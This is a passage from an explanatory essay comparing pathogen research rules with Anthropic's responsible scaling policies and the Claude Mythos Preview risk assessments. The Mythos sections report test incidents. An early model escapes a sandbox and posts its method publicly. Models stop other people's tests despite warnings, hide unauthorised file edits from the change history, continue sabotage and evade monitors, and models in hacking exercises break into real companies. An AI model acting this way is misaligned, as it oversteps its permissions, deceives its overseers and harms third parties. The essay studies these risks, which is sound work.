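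The 2025 order had similar effects. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. This is less reassuring if an experiment would make the bacterium resist those antibiotics. The case for stopping some of the other projects seems weaker, because they studied antibodies and did not work directly with pathogens.

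Part of the trouble is that one of the seven outcomes, "altering the host range" of an agent, read literally, includes a change that stops a virus from infecting people. The rules therefore rely on the second condition, about consequences for society, to separate harmful changes from beneficial ones. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objected that the categories are so broad that stopping research in them would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

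Narrower definitions miss some dangerous research. Earlier policies relied partly on lists of agents, and a list can't include a pathogen that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous. The US Government therefore describes its new policy as a shift from lists to risk. A definition can also be too narrow if it depends on what the researchers intend. The 2025 order covered research that would "seek or achieve" a listed outcome, which left out experiments that might produce one unintentionally. The 2026 policy added the words about substantial risk to cover these experiments.

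The addition requires scientists to predict their results. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, objects in the *Science* report that they often can't, which is why they do the experiment. The policy addresses this by making the duty last throughout the project. If the work unexpectedly starts to look like prohibited research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report the change can lead to the loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Even Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, is quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* as saying the outcome could be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive".

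Regulators also need a baseline against which to measure any gain. One team told Undark that it had put naturally occurring mutations from the Covid-19 virus into a weakened version of the virus, which then grew better and made animals sicker. The modified virus was still less vigorous than the original strain from Wuhan, and the researchers argued that it could not compete with the strains already circulating. NIH sent the proposal for special review anyway. The team applied in February 2022 and was rejected in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so much time.

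### Benefits and accidents

Supporters of the bird flu studies say that public health agencies have used the results. Kawaoka said the results showed that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that researchers check new H5N1 viruses for the kinds of changes the two laboratories identified, and prioritize viruses with those changes for vaccine development.

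Lipsitch doubts that we can learn much from laboratory results about what a virus will do in nature. His example is a mutation that crippled a common flu strain in the laboratory but later helped a drug-resistant strain that spread around the world, because the rest of the virus had changed in the meantime. He also says that the H5N1 studies contributed nothing new to countermeasures for people. Sutton presents evidence that agencies use the findings to set priorities, which is a real benefit, but it does not show that the findings have prevented an outbreak or that safer research could not have supplied the same information.

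The evidence on accidents is also incomplete. Undark cites a count of more than 2,300 laboratory infections between 1979 and 2015, at all biosafety levels. More than 300 infections, eight of them fatal, occurred in the first two decades of this century. These figures show that containment fails, but they cover all kinds of laboratory work and don't measure the chance that one experiment will start a pandemic. Lipsitch and a co-author tried to estimate that chance from infection data in 2014, but several prominent virologists replied that the pair had misread it. Covid-19 doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody has established whether it came from a laboratory or from wild animals.

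The disagreement matters because the possible loss is enormous. Suppose an experiment could start a pandemic that would kill ten million people. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected toll is 100 deaths, which few ferret studies could justify. If the chance is one in ten billion, it is a thousandth of a death, and a small improvement in vaccines would outweigh it. Nobody has good enough data to tell which of these figures is closer to the truth.

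A prohibition avoids the need to choose, but it has its own risks. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, worries that restrictions will push the work into countries with weaker rules. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that he would rather spend money on facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

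### From pathogens to AI models

The 2026 policy treats AI differently, even within biology. Researchers may generally still use computer models to design new biological agents, but the restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology instead of prohibiting funding for it.

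A good reason not to copy the prohibition for AI in general is that better reasoning makes a language model more useful to accountants, doctors and schoolchildren. A flu virus that spreads more easily, by contrast, has gained one specific ability, which is useful only to people who study the danger or want to cause it. Refusing to fund any improvement in reasoning would be like refusing to train better biologists because a few of them might make weapons.

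But a general gain can include specific dangerous ones. A model that gets better at programming may also get better at finding software flaws that a thief could exploit. Alder's second model was better at programming than its first, but its score on the pathogen test also rose, from 40 to 55. Under a rule modelled on the 2026 policy, the programming gain would trigger nothing, but the pathogen gain could count whether or not Alder had sought it. Alder would also have to keep testing during training, and stop if the pathogen score rose unexpectedly.

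The rule makes no exception for safeguards, and this part is harder to apply to AI. Nobody can restrict a virus to people who have consented to be infected, but Alder can train its model to refuse requests about pathogens, put a filter in front of it and cut off customers who try to get round both. These measures may fail, but they allow most people to use the model without receiving its most dangerous help. The comparison with a virus is closer if Alder publishes the model for anyone to download, or if a thief copies it, because Alder then can't maintain the filter or recall the copies.

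Alder's marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what people could already create without its model, also depends on the baseline. If a rival's model that scores 60 is already free to download, Alder's rise to 55 may add little. The Covid-19 researchers made this argument about their weakened virus, and it is reasonable if the comparison is accurate. But it also gives developers an excuse to follow one another to more dangerous abilities, since each can point to a rival that has already made them available.

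## Anthropic's scaling policy: safeguards tied to capability, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company would keep making its AI models more capable, but it promised to strengthen its safeguards whenever a model reached a set level of danger, and to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. This was less drastic than the 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

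The policy was a set of if-then commitments, an idea Anthropic credits to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop.

### How the policy worked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is the last and most detailed version of the original scheme. It begins with capability thresholds. A model reaches one of these, CBRN-3, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic measured this help against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, Anthropic cannot use a rival's release of the same ability as an excuse.

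Anthropic fully tested any model that was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. This meant a gain equivalent to using four times as much computing power in training, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. To measure capability alone, testers used versions of the model without its safety training, which a thief could remove and a clever user might get round. Unless Anthropic could then make the case that the model fell short of the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

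A model that passed a threshold had to meet a higher AI Safety Level (ASL). All Anthropic's models had to meet ASL-2, which included training them to refuse harmful requests. CBRN-3 required ASL-3, which combined a deployment standard and a security standard. Under the deployment standard, persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous ability should fail. The security standard should protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from criminal gangs and terrorists, though not from a government that targets Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected the security standard to occupy 5–10% of its employees. This figure was only an estimate of what the standard would take, although it resembles a fixed-ratio duty.

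If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking all answers on a subject. If no such measures were available, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also could not train an equally capable model until it met the ASL-3 security standard. The 2023 version made a broader promise, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

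Anthropic described its safeguards as "proportional" to a model's risks, but the policy was a series of threshold duties and contained no ratio.

### Acting without proof

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice build a weapon, though it had not found that the model could.

Anthropic (2026) later explained the difficulty in a post about its policy. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time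 they finish.

The policy required developers to add safeguards when it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Alder, whose second model scored 55 against a threshold of 60, would have to add them if the pathogen test could be wrong by ten points. This is close to Jonas's rule of giving more weight to the worse forecast. A gain in capability could therefore require more safeguards before anyone knew whether it made the model dangerous. The tests that used to show the models were safe could no longer do so, and no better tests were ready.

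Anthropic says that to comply with the policy it built more accurate classifiers, which are filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It also says it met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost. These are the company's own judgements, but even thezvi, a harsh critic, agrees that the policy led to modestly stronger safeguards.

Anthropic also loosened the rules. In 2024 it extended the longest gap between full evaluations from three months to six, after disclosing that it had once missed the deadline by three days. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it reached the level below. In May 2025, the same month it had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, it narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with sophisticated means of stealing a model. Anthropic had a reason for each change. For the last, it argued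 that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic is not tightly bound by a standard it can change in the month it has to meet it.

Another threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, much as the threshold would have required, and abolished the threshold two weeks later.

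### Version 3.0

The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because ambiguous results had made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, governments had moved slowly, and the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. For the last reason, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers its own top level of security, SL5, "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

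Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
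| Helps expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Apply those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Could sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the model's abilities and inclinations, and on how Anthropic monitors it | A strong argument that the model will not carry out such sabotage |
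| Could greatly speed up research, including AI research | Carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage. It says it can't guarantee safety by itself for automated research, the most demanding threshold.

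Two kinds of document now partly replace the pause. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that estimates the danger from its models, including some that only its own staff use, and explains why the benefits justify that danger. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals, which it grades in public. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was for the company to find ways around its own filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays for finding them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would manage this by January 2027, but it declared the goal complete in October 2026. The roadmap has therefore produced at least some work that the company was not sure it would finish, although Anthropic itself judged whether the goal had been met.

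Williams and Freund would have liked firmer promises, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals. That would set a fixed floor for safety effort and be far easier to check than a "strong argument".

### What changed after February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Anthropic still listed the July version, 3.4, as current on 2 December.

Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 had set it at the point where a model could fit two years of past AI progress into one, and some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which is harder because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make progress twice as fast. In the example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a normal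 year brings a threefold gain from computing power and a threefold gain from better algorithms, or ninefold in total, so two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain. Version 2.2 had used the same method but estimated a normal year's gain at 35-fold, which made its threshold roughly 1,000-fold.

By version 3.4, Anthropic's models would also cross this threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

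Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy. The trust can now ask for an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of weapon. In 3.0, the threshold had applied to models that "significantly help" expert teams cause harm far beyond that of Covid-19. By 3.4, the harm only had to be comparable to that of Covid-19, but the model had to replace one of the few hundred or so specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. The amended threshold covers smaller catastrophes but requires a more capable model, so it is hard to say whether it is stricter overall.

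The revisions also changed who can check the company. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised all regular staff the complete Risk Reports. In version 3.4, it promises the complete reports to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted copy to the rest. But it must now disclose every redaction in the public version.

None of these revisions restored the promise to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit, and version 3.4 says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

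### If others carry on

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to the public comes from all AI developers together. If one stops to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. The world may then be less safe than if that developer had carried on. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

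The argument holds only if a pause would increase the risk from rivals by more than the risk it removes. Suppose Alder's work adds a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and Birch, a less careful rival, adds 3%, for a total of about 4%. If Alder stops, its 1% disappears, but Birch may become more dangerous because it gains Alder's customers and engineers and no longer benefits from Alder's safety research. If Birch's risk rises only to 3.5%, the pause makes the public safer, but if it rises to 5%, Alder should have carried on. Anthropic does not estimate these risks, and its argument leaves out ways a pause could make rivals safer. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signalled danger and might have prompted action on the collective problem.

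In the tugboat case, other owners' carelessness was no defence. Anthropic argues instead that the precaution itself would do harm, and Hand's formula does not require a precaution that prevents no harm overall. But even where this argument works, it excuses a developer only from precautions that would make it lose its place in the race. A filter on dangerous requests protects the public whatever Birch does, and Anthropic has kept its filters. On Fletcher's view, a developer that carries on for good reasons would still have to compensate the people it injures.

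Another difficulty is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose three companies each add a 1% risk. If one stops, the others take over its business and the total risk rises slightly, so each company, considered alone, is right to continue. But if all three stopped, the risk would disappear. The argument may excuse a developer from stopping alone, but it also gives that developer a strong reason to seek a rule that stops everyone. A company that used the argument and then lobbied against common rules would undermine its own excuse for continuing.

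Anthropic largely accepts this. Its policy recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough. If the company judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its rivals are doing the same, its Risk Report must explain what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust must then approve the report.

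In March 2026, Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic was doing less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning required. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had written that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. One of his critics replied, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that political will depends partly on what the leading developers tell the public. Anthropic has since done more. In October it planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

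The policy also includes promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This condition makes sense because a company far ahead can stop without handing the lead to anyone. But companies know little about their rivals' unreleased models, so clear evidence will be rare. The promise would not require a developer two months ahead to delay, even though that developer would be the first to create each new danger.

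Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety, delaying if needed, when there is strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can show it has contained the risk. The promise doesn't apply if even one of them falls short. In a third case, where a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, the company will make "a significant effort" to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

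### Other companies' frameworks

Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months of the first RSP. OpenAI's April 2025 version required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each company sets its own thresholds, so a model could trigger extra safeguards at one company but not at another.

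Like Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed exceptions in response to rivals' actions. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly. Anthropic's first policy had allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed them if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world.

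Williams and Freund therefore consider version 3.0 partly a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with a high standard that it could lower if others fell short, and now it begins with a lower one that it will raise if others do well or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters in practice because Anthropic would have had to justify going ahead under the old policy, whereas now someone else has to show that the conditions for holding back are met. Williams and Freund also worry that companies that copied the original policy will weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports, which no other frontier developer published at the time.

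### A broken promise?

Many people who follow AI safety thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. He and thezvi point to an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic for doubting the policy and said the conditions for a pause "are very clear". Hubinger replies that he meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

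In thezvi's view, the harm goes beyond this one promise. People chose jobs and supported Anthropic because of it, and other companies and governments now have less reason to believe any developer's commitments. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". He said it made no sense to promise to stop alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political climate would be by 2026. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were, and said this showed poor judgement. He still thinks the new policy is better.

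Some critics agree with him on that point. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Williams and Freund changed their minds as they studied the new version, and now prefer that Anthropic dropped the promise openly. They reason that it could otherwise have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception for rivals, which would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. The old thresholds had created a similar temptation, because declaring that a model had crossed one could bring a very expensive pause.

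The charge that Anthropic misled people is well supported, since one of its own employees largely accepts it. The charge that it should have kept its promise is weaker, because it depends on the collective action argument being wrong. The order of events is discouraging for the claim that duties should grow with capability, because it suggests that developers are most likely to abandon a self-imposed duty at the capability levels where it should demand the most of them. Anthropic kept its promise at ASL-3, where the safeguards were affordable, but withdrew it before reaching the levels where the models would be more dangerous and the safeguards far more expensive.

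### Crossing the research threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In a 10 November filing with the American financial regulator, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said it had based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its general rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

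In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then.

The nearest threshold in version 2.2 would have required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights, although Anthropic never defined that standard in detail. The company would have had to specify the safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold. Under version 3.4, the roadmap's projects and the promises that depend on competitors apply once a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic must also obtain an external review of any Risk Report that covers such models and has significant redactions.

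External review is a real check, but the public can see only part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. If so, publishing it might add to the danger, but without it readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

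At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The policy did not require the pause. The old promise went further, covering training as well as release. In the spring, thezvi had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. In early December, it was too soon to tell whether the pause would meet that test.

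## Claude Mythos Preview: better aligned and riskier at once

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after its rewritten scaling policy took effect, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model much more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and behavior in tests, the company called it the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin", but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

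If both judgements are right, a developer can improve a model's behaviour and still owe more care than before.

### The skilled guide

Anthropic compares the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places. The added danger can outweigh the guide's extra care.

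Anthropic gives three reasons why this applies to AI. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad aim or badly misunderstands a request. It often solves problems in ways that wouldn't occur to the average user, who then finds it harder to notice that something is wrong. And because it usually does good work, people give it more access and check on it less. Greater capability therefore leads to greater autonomy, even if the developer never intended it.

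The comparison leaves out people who never agreed to the risk. A guide's clients choose to climb, but a bank's customers may not know that the bank has given an AI system access to its computers. They face the kind of unequal risk that Fletcher thought entitled victims to compensation.

Anthropic's tests support the claim that behaviour improved. Destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier, according to *Overview*, an online guide to the system card. Attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads used to succeed about 20% of the time and now almost never do.

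The worst incidents involved early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. It escaped and emailed the researcher, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another incident, a researcher asked it to stop one test running on a server, and it stopped all similar tests, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a third, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history.

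Anthropic is fairly confident that these were reckless attempts to finish a task and that the model had no hidden aim. The company found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions of Claude Code, its programming tool, and none with the final version of the model.

The company had tried to prevent such surprises by holding, for the first time, a 24-hour review before letting staff use a new model widely. The model passed, and the company says it did not know at that point how much risk the early versions posed. The trouble occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which the company's automated tests had not imitated well. A model that can work unsupervised for hours can fail in ways that a short test won't reveal, so the model's capability made the reassuring results less informative.

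### Attempts, successes and damage

A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report published alongside the system card, assesses the two conditions separately. The company judged whether Mythos Preview would make an attempt from the model's behaviour in tests, in training and in early use by staff. It then considered whether its own monitoring and security would stop an attempt, and how well the model could act without being noticed.

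The company applied this method to six ways the model could cause a disaster. For example, the model might hide a weakness in important code, corrupt the training data of later models, or copy its own weights to an outside server. All six concern the model's use inside Anthropic, so withholding the model from the public does not remove these risks.

Anthropic gives its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very low". Putting numbers on the same reasoning shows how a better-behaved model can do more harm:

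Expected harm = number of uses × chance of an attempt per use × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose Alder's second model attempts something harmful a tenth as often as its first. The table compares the first model's expected harm over a year with the second model's under two kinds of release.

| | First model | Second model, wide release | Second model, restricted release |
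|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 4 million | 1 million |
| Chance of an attempt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attempts | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Successes | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Damage per success | $10,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $1 million | $60,000 |

With a wide release, customers use the second model four times as much, its attempts are five times as likely to succeed, and each success does five times the damage. Together these factors multiply the harm by 100, which outweighs the tenfold fall in the rate of attempts, so total harm rises tenfold. With a restricted release, Alder holds the workload steady, monitors the model and limits its access to sensitive systems. The other factors then multiply the harm only sixfold, which is less than the tenfold fall in attempts, so total harm falls.

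Alder's duty therefore depends partly on decisions it makes after training. Alder can't easily remove the model's ability to program, but it can decide how many people use the model and what the model can access.

The calculation uses averages, which would be misleading if a model misbehaved mainly when it had a good chance of success. Anthropic tested for this by giving the model secret side tasks and telling it to attempt only those it was confident it could do unnoticed. In one set of tests, it attempted a single task and went unnoticed about 35% of the time, much more often than usual. In the other set, the same instruction made it less successful. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not reliably choose occasions when it would succeed, though neither set closely matched the dangers that concerned Anthropic.

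Coherence matters for the same reason. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, where a model pursues a bad aim almost everywhere, from misalignment that appears only in rare circumstances. A coherently misaligned model is more likely to act on its best opportunities and could combine many small actions into something serious, but testers also have more chances to catch it. Anthropic considers this kind of misalignment the most severe but is more confident that its tests would find it.

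### Very low, but higher

The company rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". To support this rating, it listed several reasons for reassurance for each of the six routes, such as code reviews or the lack of any sign of a hidden aim, and rated each reason weak or moderate. These reasons can add up to a strong case if they are largely independent, but the case is weaker than it looks if one flaw in the monitoring undermines several of them.

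On some tests, though, Mythos Preview seemed riskier than earlier models. On one set of secret side tasks, earlier models had almost never escaped notice when they wrote out long reasoning, while Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. An outside partner also had an early version take over AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, and it was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. The set-up was artificial, since the model had not started the sabotage itself, but Anthropic still thought the result relevant.

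The company also found that a technical error had let the program that scored the model see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of the episodes in one stage of training. A model scored this way might learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make it harder for people to spot bad intentions in that reasoning. The company doesn't know whether this happened. The same error had affected Opus 4.6.

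Anthropic thought such errors posed no significant danger at this level of capability, but that they showed a standard of rigour "that would be insufficient for more capable future models". This comes close to saying that the duty grows with capability. Even if staff are just as careful, an error that is tolerable with one model can become unacceptable with a more capable one, because that model could do more harm by exploiting it.

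Keeping the same safeguards would not be enough either. Anthropic wrote that "we must accelerate our progress on risk mitigations" to keep the risk low. The formula suggests that this work gets harder with each model. If each new model quadruples the product of uses, chance of success and damage, the rate of harmful attempts must fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000 and then to 1 in 160,000 to keep expected harm the same. Safety must then grow in fixed proportion to danger, but that doesn't determine what share of its budget a developer should spend on safety.

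### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview was also unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. With little human help, it could find "zero-days" (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. In one test, Anthropic gave it crashes found in an old version of Firefox and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

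Outside testers found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. The model failed in a simulation of industrial equipment, and it could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software safely.

These skills can help both defenders and attackers. Claude had already helped find flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Attackers who knew of the same flaws could have exploited them before the fix was ready.

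Anthropic therefore gave the model first to a limited group of partners that maintain important software, including open-source projects, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. This scheme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic notes that its scaling policy did not require this, and none of that policy's four main thresholds was about hacking. A duty based on thresholds covers only the dangers listed in advance, so the company had to rely on its own judgement for this one.

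Anthropic's main safeguard under Glasswing was choosing who could use the model. It monitored for three kinds of requests: those almost nobody should make, such as for a computer worm; risky ones with some honest uses, such as writing a break-in program; and ordinary work, such as searching for flaws. It blocked none of them, because its partners needed to do this work.

A good deal therefore depends on who has access to the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* raises the possibility that unauthorised users obtain the model and cause a serious failure, deliberately or accidentally. A head start also helps only if defenders use it. A flaw in a browser that updates itself may be fixed within weeks, but the same flaw could remain for years in a hospital scanner that nobody updates.

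### From chosen users to blocked tasks

By June 2026, Anthropic had found a way to sell a model of this kind to the general public. Anthropic (2026) describes a single new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Glasswing had instead given a few trusted people access with almost no restrictions on use.

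The safeguards inconvenience honest users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called Fable 5 very obviously the best model available, but complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions were passed to the weaker Opus 4.8. Customers also had to let the company keep their data for 30 days.

General release increases the number of uses, and the filters are meant to reduce the chance that misuse succeeds. They do less to prevent harm from misalignment, because a model can delete the wrong files while doing a harmless task. They also give no protection when switched off, as several incidents during testing showed.

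In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

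On four other occasions, Claude models taking part in hacking exercises broke into real companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had set the exercises up wrongly. Much of the fault lies with the people who ran the tests, since the models had reason to believe that their targets were not real, but the same mistake would have harmed nobody if the models couldn't hack.

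The search for these incidents shows how hard it is to measure rare events. Anthropic first checked about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It found the fourth, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, only while gathering records for outside reviewers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious.

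Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents. Anthropic later explained the new rating reflected greater uncertainty. It also said it had no plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Withholding Model 2 protects the public from misuse by customers, but it leaves the six internal routes open if staff rely on the model for their work.

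### METR's review

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

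The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

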